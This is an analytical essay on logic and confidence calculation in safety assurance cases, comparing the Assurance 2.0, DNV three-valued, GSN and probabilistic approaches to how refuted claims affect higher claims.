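To argue that S is unsafe, an author might put "not" in front of each side:

¬(Aok ∧ Bok ∧ ABok) → ¬Sok

By De Morgan's law, to deny that all of several statements are true is to assert that at least one is false. The negative argument can therefore also take the form

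¬Aok ∨ ¬Bok ∨ ¬ABok → ¬Sok

Negative arguments usually join their subclaims by "or" because one bad situation can be enough to show that a system is unsafe. To show that it is safe, an author has to deal with every situation.

De Morgan's law is always valid, but Bloomfield and colleagues call negating both sides of the implication invalid in general. It is valid only if the original implication can be strengthened to an equivalence. Suppose that B draws its power through A and so never runs alone. Bok might be false because S would be dangerous with only B working, yet S could still be safe because that situation never arises. The positive argument would have covered a situation it didn't need to, which does no harm, but the negative argument would lead to the false conclusion that S is unsafe.

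The wording of their own example contains a mistake of this kind. In plain English, their negative subclaims are that A is not working safely, that B is not working safely, and that neither is, and they hold that any one of these is enough to make S unsafe. This cannot be right, because either subsystem is enough to keep S safe, and B takes over when A fails. The step is plausible only if ¬Aok means that S is unsafe when A alone is working. An author who negates a sound positive argument cannot assume that its justification also supports the negated version.

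The tool's designers added a separate "or" block rather than keep a single decomposition block and read it as "and" in positive arguments and "or" in negative ones. With a separate block, the author has to make the choice and the assessor can see it. The parent claim of an "or" block is true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, and unsupported otherwise.

Bloomfield and colleagues see almost no use for this block in positive arguments. An author may want to offer two arguments for a claim in case the assessors dislike one of them, but with an "or" the author could complete one and leave the other empty, so the assessors would have no alternative. Bloomfield and colleagues make an exception for generic templates, in which different products satisfy the same claim in different ways.

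### Arguing by elimination

Negative arguments are the basis of eliminative argumentation, a method that supports a claim by refuting the reasons it might be false. Francis Bacon proposed this approach for scientific theories in 1620. At Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it to assurance cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012).

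The motive for arguing by elimination is partly psychological, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The fleet had flown for 30 years, and investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. An author who has to list reasons for doubt and address each one is less likely to take safety for granted.

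Goodenough and his co-authors express confidence in a claim as "i out of n", where n is the number of reasons for doubting the claim that an author has identified and i is the number eliminated. They illustrate this with a program made of four blocks of code, in which any execution of a block would reveal a gross error in it. One successful test runs through three of the blocks, so confidence that no block contains such an error is 3 out of 4. They insist that this is not 75%, because the pair of numbers records how many doubts there were and how many remain. A score of 0 out of 4 means that nobody has eliminated any doubts yet, not that the claim is false. "Unsupported" has much the same meaning in Assurance 2.0.

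Assurance 2.0 favours positive arguments but also accommodates this style. The author writes the positive claim at the top, points an exact defeater at it, and then tries to refute the defeater. For the electric light, the top claim is "the light is OK", the exact defeater is "the light is faulty", and an "or" block beneath the defeater lists the reasons the light might be faulty. If the author refutes "the light is faulty", the exact defeater's rule makes "the light is OK" true.

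### A worked example with two levels of doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues work through a more elaborate argument about the same light that uses both sorts of defeater. It begins with the ordinary positive argument, in which every premise and the top claim are true.

A reviewer then raises the objection about future failures as an exploratory defeater pointing to the sideclaim. An "or" block supports the objection with three possibilities: the bulb works now but wears out, the switch may soon fail, or the wiring may soon fail.

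The developers answer only the possibility about the bulb. Their exact defeater for it is "the bulb has a long life", which they support with another "or" block: either the bulb is an LED or it is labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. "The bulb has a long life" is not obviously the exact negation of "the bulb is OK now but wears out", and Bloomfield and colleagues note that the block's justification should explain why it is, perhaps by making both claims more precise.

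The evidence is that the bulb is an LED. The statuses then pass upward as follows.

| Claim | What determines its status | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | the evidence is present | true |
| The bulb has a long life (exact defeater) | an "or" block with one true subclaim | true |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out | a true exact defeater points to it | false |
| The switch may soon fail | nobody has developed it | unsupported |
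| The wiring may soon fail | nobody has developed it | unsupported |
| The three cases are insufficient (exploratory defeater) | an "or" block with no true subclaim | unsupported |
| Nothing else needs considering (sideclaim) | an unsupported defeater points to it | unsupported |
| The light is OK | its sideclaim is unsupported | unsupported |

The top claim has gone from true to unsupported, although the developers have won the only point they contested. Bloomfield and colleagues are content with this result because the investigation has drawn attention to future failures. They would now rewrite the positive argument to cover the future as well as the present, and mark the defeater as dealt with. They add that, in practice, a developer who found the objection convincing would concede it at once and revise the argument.

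But suppose the developers carry on. They find a switch rated for decades of use and wiring that will outlast the house, and they use two more exact defeaters to make "the switch may soon fail" and "the wiring may soon fail" false. All three grounds for the reviewer's objection are now false. However, the "or" block still has no true subclaim, so nothing above it changes status, and the objection and the top claim are both still unsupported.

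### Refuting every reason does not refute the claim

The simpler argument by elimination has the same problem. Suppose the electrician tests the bulb, the switch and the wiring and finds nothing wrong. Then "the bulb is faulty", "the switch is faulty" and "the wiring is faulty" are all false. The rule for "or" blocks makes "the light is faulty" unsupported, and the rule for exact defeaters then makes "the light is OK" unsupported too. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues present this argument as a way to assure that the light is OK.

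They do not draw this consequence, but it follows directly from their rules and agrees with the rest of their account. They say the reviewer's objection in the longer example is unsupported because none of its subclaims is true, a reason that would apply equally if all of them were false. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise allow only counter-evidence and exact defeaters to make a claim false, and an "or" block is neither.

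Direct evidence against "the light is faulty" would solve the problem. If the electrician presses the switch and the light comes on, that may be strong enough evidence to make "the light is faulty" false, which makes the top claim true. But this tests the whole light, so the electrician would not have needed the list of reasons.

The argument fails low in the tree, where refuting the three reasons for a claim does not refute the claim. The higher step, from "the light is not faulty" to "the light is OK", is valid in Bloomfield and Rushby's system because the exact defeater allows it. Some logicians, called intuitionists, reject the general principle behind that step, that a statement is true if its negation is false. Bloomfield and Rushby consider adopting the intuitionists' stricter logic for assurance cases but decide against it because checking every step would be too onerous.

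### The missing premise is that the list is complete

The verdict "unsupported" is nevertheless correct for the argument as it stands, because even if every reason on the list were false, the light could still be faulty for a reason not listed, such as a blown fuse.

Let D be "the light is faulty" and R₁, R₂ and R₃ the three reasons. The "or" block asserts

R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ R₃ → D

The tests have established that all three reasons are false. To conclude from the block alone that D is false would be to deny the antecedent. The conclusion needs the implication in the other direction:

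D → R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ R₃

In words, if the light is faulty, it is faulty for one of the listed reasons, so the list is exhaustive. This implication is equivalent to

¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ ¬R₃ → ¬D

which is the converse condition for the "or" block. Since ¬R₁ is "the bulb is OK", and so on, and ¬D is "the light is OK", it is also the original positive argument: if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, the light is OK. That argument had a sideclaim, that these are all the parts that matter, and an author who argues by elimination needs it just as much.

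The omission is easy to overlook because the "or" block doesn't need the sideclaim. A broken switch makes the light faulty whatever other parts it has, so a reviewer will rightly find the block sound, and nothing in it prompts them to ask whether the list is complete.

Goodenough and his co-authors, who brought eliminative argumentation into assurance cases, do ask that question. In the example of the four blocks of code, they list as a separate doubt that someone may have failed to identify all the blocks. *Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, treats the keypad of a medical device in the same way. It names three design errors that could lead a user to enter a wrong value: keys placed so that a finger presses two at once, ambiguous markings, and keys that register twice. The argument is that the design no longer causes wrong entries because all the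 *identified* errors have been mitigated. The paper attaches to this inference the doubt that some relevant design errors have not been identified, and whoever makes the argument has to eliminate that doubt along with the others.

Goodenough (2015) gives a case in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* where the corresponding doubt is plainly justified. The argument is that a system is reliable enough because an automatic analysis of its code found no errors. The doubt is that the system may have other kinds of errors, and Goodenough names several that such an analysis cannot find, including timing errors and mistakes in the requirements.

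Diemert and colleagues write that listing doubts only replaces the question whether the subclaims fully support the top claim with the question "Have all doubts been identified?" The new question needs its own argument. For a list of the ways a component can fail, the argument might be that experienced people compiled the list by a systematic method. Diemert and colleagues expect some doubt to remain even then, and they want the author to report it as a risk.

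Bloomfield and Rushby come close to the same point when they discuss hazards. They write that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument that goes through the list really shows that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. But they say this about assurance cases in general and do not connect it with the rule for "or" blocks. In their account of eliminative arguments, they describe how to break "the system is unsafe" down into detailed claims, such as that the software may generate a runtime exception, and how to refute those claims, but not how to carry the refutations up to the top claim. The publication page for Bloomfield and colleagues' 2024 report lists no correction to the rules. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes account of how subclaims eliminate concerns about their parent claim,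 but in calculating a probability, not in assigning one of the three statuses.

The existing rules offer some ways around the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers mark a defeater as addressed once they are satisfied that they have answered the doubt, even if the argument against it is incomplete. The tool then treats the defeater as a comment. This would deal with the reviewer's objection about future failures, but it would not help the simpler argument, where only the exact defeater could support "the light is OK".

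An author could instead point another exact defeater, "the light is not faulty", at "the light is faulty". An "and" block would support it, with subclaims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are not faulty. If those subclaims and the sideclaim about completeness are true, the top claim is true. But this is the positive argument with two negations added, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a double negation achieves nothing.

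A more direct repair would be to extend the rule for "or" blocks so that the parent claim is false when every subclaim is false and a sideclaim that the list of subclaims is exhaustive is true. This is the equivalence exception again, with the reasons joined by "or", and it would let an argument by elimination reach its conclusion. The author would have to support the sideclaim as Diemert and colleagues suggest, by explaining who drew up the list and how. A reviewer could still object that something might be missing, and the developers could accept that objection as a residual risk if they could justify it. Assurance 2.0 would then count the objection as false, and "the light is OK" would be true.

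## The case for passing falsity upward when the justification holds

Researchers at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, have proposed a much broader exception with colleagues at NTNU and the University of Stavanger. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, let falsity pass through any interior block whose sideclaim is true. They call the sideclaim the justification, B, and the combined subclaims the sub-argument, A. The status of the parent claim C is then

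C = A if B is true, otherwise uncertain

In this account, the third status is "uncertain", which Assurance 2.0 calls "unsupported". If the justification holds, the parent claim has the same status as its subclaims. If the justification does not hold, nobody knows whether the step from the subclaims to the parent claim works, so the parent claim is uncertain whatever their status.

| Sub-argument A | Justification B | C under the DNV rule | C under Assurance 2.0 |
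|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| uncertain | true | uncertain | unsupported |
| **false** | **true** | **false** | **unsupported** |
| true | uncertain | uncertain | unsupported |
| uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | unsupported |
| false | uncertain | uncertain | unsupported |
| true | false | uncertain | unsupported |
| uncertain | false | uncertain | unsupported |
| false | false | uncertain | unsupported |

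The two methods disagree in only one of the nine rows, where the subclaims are false and the justification is true.

### Why a sideclaim might count differently from a subclaim

Hafver and colleagues complain mainly that Assurance 2.0 treats a doubtful sideclaim exactly like a doubtful subclaim. An assessor seems to learn different things from the two. A broken switch is a fact about the electric light, whereas an incomplete list of parts is a fault in the argument and may not affect whether the light works. DNV researchers had already separated the two in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). There, confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on the validity of the inference, which the justification expresses.

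Assurance 2.0 treats the sideclaim W as one more premise for the parent claim C, alongside the subclaims S, because W → (S → C) is equivalent to (W and S) → C. Bloomfield and Rushby kept this view in December 2025, describing the distinction between sideclaims and subclaims as methodological. They find the distinction useful because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt and deserve separate scrutiny.

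Hafver and colleagues point out that the equivalence belongs to two-valued logic, and they argue that a third value makes it easy to treat the two kinds of premise differently. But the difference comes from the new rule, which is a way of calculating C and not an implication. A third value alone is not enough, because with Kleene's strong tables both formulas still amount to ¬W ∨ ¬S ∨ C and so always have the same value.

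The new rule treats the subclaims and the justification differently only when one is true and the other false. False subclaims with a true justification make the parent claim false, whereas true subclaims with a false justification leave it uncertain. If the parent claim were uncertain in both cases, the rule would be identical to the Assurance 2.0 rule. Hafver and colleagues therefore cannot treat sideclaims differently from subclaims without passing falsity upward.

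### When knowledge is strong enough for "true" or "false"

To apply the rule, an assessor must give a status to each claim at the bottom of the argument. Many methods give these claims probabilities, but Hafver and colleagues object that a probability does not show how somebody arrived at it. Once a probability of 0.9 has entered a calculation, nobody can tell whether it came from years of data or from a guess. Hafver and colleagues instead use "strength of knowledge", a concept from risk analysis. They call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and otherwise they call it uncertain.

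Knowledge is strong if it meets four criteria. The first two concern what the evidence says, and the others concern whether to trust it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and people have actively looked for counter-evidence. |
| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and hidden assumptions. |
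| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified the evidence. |
| Method | The method is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have judged a new method appropriate. |

These criteria are stricter in one respect than the test for counter-evidence in Assurance 2.0. Under that test, one failed run in the metal press example could cause "the software has no faults" to be assessed as false even though the assessor still thought it probably true. Under the criterion of direction, a single run that the test equipment might have misread would not be enough for that assessment.

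If knowledge is weak, a claim can still serve as an assumption if someone can control it, which requires a reliable way to enforce the claim, or to detect that it no longer holds and respond. If the people making the case can't control it themselves, it may be reasonable to demand that somebody else do so. A claim that fails this test too is uncertain, though they can try to break it down into claims that are easier to settle.

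### The crack-detection example

Hafver and colleagues illustrate the method with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks on par with human experts who inspect the structure close up. They support it with the proxy claim that the tool's hit rate on a set of test images is on par with the experts' on the same images. The justification for this substitution is that the experts' performance on images is representative of their performance in a physical inspection.

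They suppose that knowledge of the hit rates is strong, since the results are clear and statistically valid and come from trusted people and methods. They also suppose strong knowledge that the test images resemble those from real inspections. They treat it as an assumption that the photographs cover at least as much of the structure as a physical inspection would, because they believe they can control and check this. The possibility that experts might find more cracks in a physical inspection than in images remains an open defeater, which makes the justification uncertain and therefore the top claim uncertain. The top claim would also be uncertain under Assurance 2.0.

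Now suppose the test had gone badly, with the tool finding 85% of the cracks in the images and the experts finding 90%. The sub-argument would be false, but the top claim would still be uncertain because the justification would be uncertain. If a further study then refuted the defeater and the assessors accepted the justification as true, the DNV rule would make the top claim false.

That conclusion may be wrong. Take "on par with" to mean "at least as good as", and let t be the tool's hit rate, e the experts' hit rate on images, and p their hit rate in a physical inspection. The sub-argument says that t ≥ e, and the top claim says that t ≥ p. The two inferences need different facts about the experts:

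If e ≥ p, then t ≥ e implies t ≥ p.

If e ≤ p, then t < e implies t < p.

Refuting the defeater shows that experts find no more cracks in person than in images, so e ≥ p. The argument needs this inequality to show that the top claim is true, but it does not help to show that the claim is false. Poor light or awkward access might reduce the experts' hit rate on site to 80%. The tool, at 85%, would then be better than a physical inspection, even though it did worse than the experts did on images.

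Suppose instead that the defeater is confirmed and the experts find 95% of cracks in person. The tool is then worse than a physical inspection, so the top claim is false. But the confirmed defeater makes the justification false, so the DNV rule rates the top claim "uncertain", even though it rates the same claim "false" when p is 80% and the claim is true.

"False" follows from the failed test only if the justification implies that experts do at least as well in person as they do on images. If "representative" means that the two hit rates are equal, it does, and the rule is right. But the only doubt that Hafver and colleagues raise about the comparison concerns the other direction, whether experts do better in person than on images. Their assumption about coverage is also one-sided. Suppose the photographs cover the whole structure, a physical inspection covers 80% of it, and the cracks are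 evenly spread. A tool with a hit rate of 85% would find 85% of all the cracks, while experts with a hit rate of 90% would find 72%.

Bloomfield and colleagues could also reach "false" in this example by treating the test result as counter-evidence. The measured claim, that the tool found 85% of the cracks and the experts 90%, would be true. An assessor would then ask how likely this result would be if the tool were as good as a physical inspection. To answer, the assessor would have to consider how the experts' performance in person compares with their performance on images, a question the DNV rule allows them to skip.

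### What the justification has to establish

The DNV rule is correct if B establishes that A and C are equivalent, as the sideclaim about the electric light's three parts did. If B establishes only that A is sufficient for C, applying the rule is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Under the rule, a bug in the press example would make "the controller is safe" false even if the hardware interlock prevented every injury.

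Hafver and colleagues describe a justification as a reason why a step, such as a substitution or calculation, is valid. They define a substitution as replacing a claim with "another equivalent or proxy claim". If the new claim is equivalent, its falsity can pass upward to the original claim, but if it is a proxy, its falsity generally can't.

An exact calculation does not guarantee an equivalence either. Suppose a database returns an item at once if it is in fast memory, and an engineer wants to show that the average wait is at most 10 milliseconds. The subclaims are that at least 90% of requested items are in fast memory and that fetching any other item takes at most 100 milliseconds. If the true figures are 88% and 50 milliseconds, the first subclaim is false. But the average wait is 0.12 × 50 = 6 milliseconds, so the parent claim is still true.

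The rule also conflicts with Hafver and colleagues' own standard for "false", which requires strong knowledge that a claim is false. They apply the four criteria only to the claims at the bottom of the argument, and parent claims get their status from the rule. If B shows only that A is sufficient for C, an assessor can have strong knowledge that A is false and no knowledge about C.

Tests provide a better case for the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model, with illustrative, made-up numbers, in which correct software always passes its tests if the test oracle is correct. Let A be "the software passed its tests", B "the oracle is correct" and C "the software is correct". If the software fails and the oracle is correct, the software must be incorrect, and the DNV rule rightly makes C false. If nobody knows whether the oracle is correct, software that fails still has a 59% chance of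 being correct, and "uncertain" is a sensible verdict. When the oracle is correct, a failure in this model is more conclusive than a pass, because incorrect software still has a 5% chance of passing.

Unlike the Assurance 2.0 rules, this rule also lets an argument by elimination reach its conclusion. But if the justification establishes only that each listed reason would make the light faulty, not that the list is complete, the rule can lead to the conclusion that a light is OK when it has an unlisted fault, such as a blown fuse.

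This possibility weakens a natural defence of the rule, that marking a claim false is at least cautious. Marking "the system is safe" false is cautious, but marking a defeater such as "the system is unsafe" false counts in the system's favour, and a mistake could put people in danger.

### The same assumption in a formula

Hafver and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of their rule, in which 0.5 stands for complete ignorance:

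P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

For example, if P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.8, P(C) is 0.72 + 0.10, or 0.82. If P(A) is 0 and P(B) is 1, P(C) is 0, which matches the disputed row of the table.

The zero comes from an assumption that the formula does not display. Let q be the probability that C is true when the justification holds but the subclaims are false. If A and B are independent, and C is certain when both hold, the full formula is

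P(C) = P(B)[P(A) + q(1 − P(A))] + 0.5(1 − P(B))

Hafver and colleagues' version is the special case where q is 0. They allow for ignorance when the justification fails but not when the subclaims fail. For the press with a good interlock, q was 0.95, so after someone found a bug, the controller would still be safe with probability 0.95 rather than 0.

Setting q to 0.5 treats both kinds of failure as complete ignorance, and the formula becomes

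P(C) = 0.5 + 0.5 P(A)P(B)

Exchanging A and B now makes no difference, and P(C) never falls below 0.5. This is the Assurance 2.0 rule in numerical form.

Hafver and colleagues suggest that their formula could show which uncertainties matter most to the conclusion, but they warn against using it, since the numbers may look more precise than the knowledge behind them. The hidden value of q is another reason for caution.

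*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* makes the corresponding assumption explicit. Its method requires two opinions about the conclusion at every step, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. Each opinion divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the worked example, the second opinion is complete disbelief, and the stated reason is that the premises are necessary for the conclusion. A reviewer who disagrees can change the second opinion to complete uncertainty, and a false premise then leaves the conclusion uncertain, as in Assurance 2.0.

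### Whether one uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain

Hafver and colleagues write that any uncertain claim or defeater will make the top claim uncertain too, and they advise assessors not to accept an argument that still contains one. An uncertain justification does make its parent claim uncertain, but whether an uncertain subclaim does too depends on the truth tables for "and" and "or", which they say extend to three values "in an obvious way".

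Their statement is wrong under Kleene's strong tables, the usual choice. Suppose the crack-detection argument had a second subclaim, that the tool raises no more false alarms than the experts, and nobody had tested it. If the hit-rate claim is false, the conjunction of the two subclaims is false even though the second is uncertain, so the top claim is false if the justification is true. An "or" can also be true when one of its claims is uncertain. If a bulb is an LED, the claim that it will last can be true even if nobody has read its label.

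The statement would be correct if "uncertain" overrode every other status, as it does in Kleene's "weak" tables. But falsity would then pass upward only once assessors had settled all the other subclaims, which would make the disputed row of the table much less important.

### The rule has not been tested on real cases

Hafver and colleagues acknowledge Bloomfield and Rushby's view that "false" cannot generally pass upward in an argument, but they do not discuss the fallacy of denying the antecedent or explain how their own rule avoids it. They say they have not yet tested or validated the method on real cases, and they hope the paper will stimulate discussion between risk and assurance specialists.

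In a related DNV paper, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) suggest three-valued logic as one way to trace confidence through large arguments, but they do not test it. Their example is an autonomous ferry, for which they had used an existing software tool to assess confidence in each step. They found that a single argument for the whole ferry would be too large and complicated, so they divided it into modules based on "contracts", which state what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold.

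To check a contract, McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether the guarantee could fail when all the assumptions are true. If it can't, the assumptions are sufficient for the guarantee but may not be necessary. For example, the ferry's motion-planning system guarantees a safe distance from obstacles, assuming it receives data about all of them. If the sensors miss a boat that is already moving away, the assumption is false, but the ferry may still keep a safe distance. The DNV rule would mark the guarantee false if the contract check were the justification.

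## The case for judgement or degrees of belief in place of a fixed rule

The Assurance 2.0 rule and the DNV rule treat a false subclaim differently, but each always gives the same result for the same statuses. Many engineers work without a fixed rule. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), experts decide case by case how a refuted claim affects the claims above it. Some researchers instead use numbers to express how strongly an assessor believes each claim.

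### Leaving the decision to experts

Volunteers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain GSN. Version 3 of the standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added a "dialectic extension" for recording objections. SCSC's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), connect the addition with criticism of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod crash.

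In GSN a claim is a "goal", and a challenge is a dashed arrow from a goal or a piece of evidence to the part of the argument in dispute. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over its target. Someone may then challenge the first challenge, and if they succeed, the cross moves to the first challenge and the original goal is valid again.

The GSN standard also uses Pollock's terms "rebutting" (disputing a claim) and "undercutting" (disputing a step), but defines them differently. In its guidance on the dialectic extension, a challenge rebuts if it is an argument and undercuts if it is evidence. A failed test that contradicts a claim therefore rebuts it in Pollock's sense but undercuts it in GSN's.

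SCSC says that whether a cross should spread to the goals above is "a matter for expert judgement". It expects authors to be more likely to restructure the argument than to trace the cross's effects, but it gives two examples of what experts might decide if they do trace them.

In one example, three goals support a higher goal. They might concern the product, the process that produced it, and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of the three, and the experts judge that the higher goal is still valid but has weaker support. In an ordinary "and" block in Assurance 2.0, the higher goal would be unsupported, however good the evidence for the other two goals was.

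In the other example, a challenge defeats the reasoning that connects a goal to the two goals beneath it. The experts still consider the upper goal true, but it is now unsupported, and the authors have to resolve this before the argument is final.

The main reason for relying on experts is that they know things the diagram leaves out. An arrow from one goal to another does not show whether the upper goal needs all its supports or only some of them. When one of three supports is false, an expert can keep the upper goal if the supports are separate lines of evidence, or reject it if they are the three essential parts of an electric light. Experts can also recognise an equivalence from the wording of the claims, which the Assurance 2.0 tool does not attempt.

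The exact status of a goal may also not matter much if people are about to rewrite the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise regard defeaters as temporary, present mainly while people develop or examine an argument.

### What expert judgement gives up

SCSC accepts that the results may vary. Two experts can reach different verdicts on the same crossed-out goal, and no software can settle which is right. In an argument with hundreds of goals, an expert may also overlook some of the goals that a defeat affects, whereas a fixed rule at least marks them all for attention.

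The notation also offers few ways to record the verdict. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a goal in GSN can only be true or refuted. The dialectic extension has a cross for "defeated" but no symbol for "unsupported" or "weakened". In both of SCSC's examples, the upper goal has no cross at the start or at the end. SCSC suggests that authors explain such decisions in the text that accompanies the diagram, so a reader who has only the diagram will miss them.

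A further problem with the example in which the reasoning fails is that the experts still believe the goal after the argument for it has failed. They may be right, but investigators in the Nimrod case criticised a belief in safety that did not depend on the argument, and the extension was meant to guard against this.

The same gap exists when software tools exchange arguments. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard from the Object Management Group, defines a common format for them. Each link has an attribute called isCounter, which is true if the link counts against its target. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) adapts the format to version 2 of GSN, which had no dialectic extension. It therefore requires isCounter to be false for both kinds of GSN link, support and context. Even if the attribute is true, it shows only that one element counts against another. A tool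 would still need a rule, or an expert, to work out the status of the claims above.

### What an entailment leaves open

Probability offers a way to express "weakened" without a new symbol. Let A be all the premises of a step and C its parent claim. The probability of C is then

P(C) = P(C | A) P(A) + P(C | not-A) P(not-A)

The justification for an argument step concerns P(C | A), the probability that the parent claim is true if the premises are true. This is 1 if the premises entail the claim. The justification does not give a value for P(C | not-A), the probability that the parent claim is true if a premise is false, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

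Suppose P(C | A) is 0.99, to allow for a small chance that the step itself is bad. The table shows the range of possible values for P(C).

| P(A) | Lowest P(C) | Highest P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The width of the range always equals P(not-A). When a premise is certainly false, the range runs from 0 to 1, which is the numerical counterpart of "unsupported".

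An assessor can also turn such a range back into a status. In many numerical methods, as Nešić et al. (2021) describe them, a claim counts as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a preset threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a cautious assessor would mark a claim true only if its lowest possible probability is at least 95%, and false only if its highest is at most 5%. In the table, the highest probability never falls below 99%, however unlikely the premises become. A false premise can therefore prevent the parent claim from being marked true but cannot cause it to be marked false, which matches the Assurance 2.0 rule.

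Getting a single number instead of a range requires a value for P(C | not-A). The DNV formula sets it to 0 when the justification holds, whereas *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* requires assessors to state an opinion about it for every step. This makes the converse condition a matter of degree. A value of 0 means that the parent claim certainly fails if its premises do, and a value near 0 means that it almost certainly does.

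### Adding up doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method calculates only the lower end of the range. They define the doubt about a claim as 1 minus the confidence in it. The doubt about a parent claim is then at most the sum of the doubts about its premises.

Suppose an assessor's confidence in the three subclaims of a deductive step is 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, and we ignore the sideclaim. The doubts are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.06, so confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.94. This is because the parent claim can be false only when at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances. It equals the sum if no two subclaims can be false together, and is smaller if they can. The bound therefore holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.97 ×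 0.99, or about 0.941, which is only slightly above the bound.

The difference between the two figures grows with more subclaims or more doubt. With twenty subclaims at 0.95 each, the doubts add up to 1 and the lower bound on confidence falls to 0, even though each subclaim is very probably true and nobody has found anything wrong with the system. A lower bound of 0 means that this calculation gives no assurance about the parent claim. Disbelief would require a low upper bound, which needs evidence against the parent claim or a low value for P(C | not-A).

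A single probability can hide this distinction, because a middling value may come from ignorance or from conflicting evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* separates the two by calculating belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the amount of evidence on each side. With the usual settings, r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2), and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). An assessor converts these into one probability by adding half the uncertainty to the belief.

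| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | As one probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 for | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 for, 4 against | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 against | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The top row corresponds to "unsupported" and the bottom row comes close to "false". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) assumes that claims at the bottom of the argument cannot be false, so it leaves out disbelief there. Whatever is not confidence is then uncertainty, and a low score can only mean a lack of support. The model therefore cannot represent a failed test.

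### How Bloomfield and Rushby now calculate confidence

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use. The calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim always gets a low figure, and the argument's shape has little effect on it. They now ask how much of the concern about a parent claim each subclaim removes, and choose a formula accordingly.

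Sometimes two subclaims address the same concern in different ways. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both miss a problem 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so the doubt is 0.5% and the confidence is 99.5%. The second subclaim raises confidence here, whereas summing the doubts would lower it.

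In other arguments, each subclaim covers part of the concern. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. For subclaims connected in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others.

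The result is then multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim, which in the two-method example is that the methods are adequately diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, confidence in the parent claim falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But testing alone gave 95%, so adding the analysis seems to have lowered confidence in the claim.

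The multiplication has this effect because it adds nothing to confidence in the parent claim for the cases in which the sideclaim fails. If the two methods are not independent, testing may still justify 95% confidence in the parent claim. The full formula would then give 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The 89.5% figure is a correct lower bound but too low as an estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the assessor's probability that a claim is true. Their older formulas give confidence in the parent claim as "at least" the calculated value, while the new formula for the sideclaim uses an equals sign.

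Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar step in an example from Stephen Barrett and colleagues. The parent claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within one week of a novel cyber attack. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within one day after that. Confidence in these is 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so summing them gives a lower bound of 0 for confidence in the parent claim. Since each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply them and get about 21.8%, which they call exact.

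The probability that all three subclaims are true is exactly 21.8%, but the parent claim may well be more probable. If detection takes two days, the update two days and the shutdown one day, the detection subclaim is false, yet the function is out of service after five days, which is within the week. The parent claim would have a probability of 21.8% only if missing any one of the three deadlines always meant missing the one-week deadline too.

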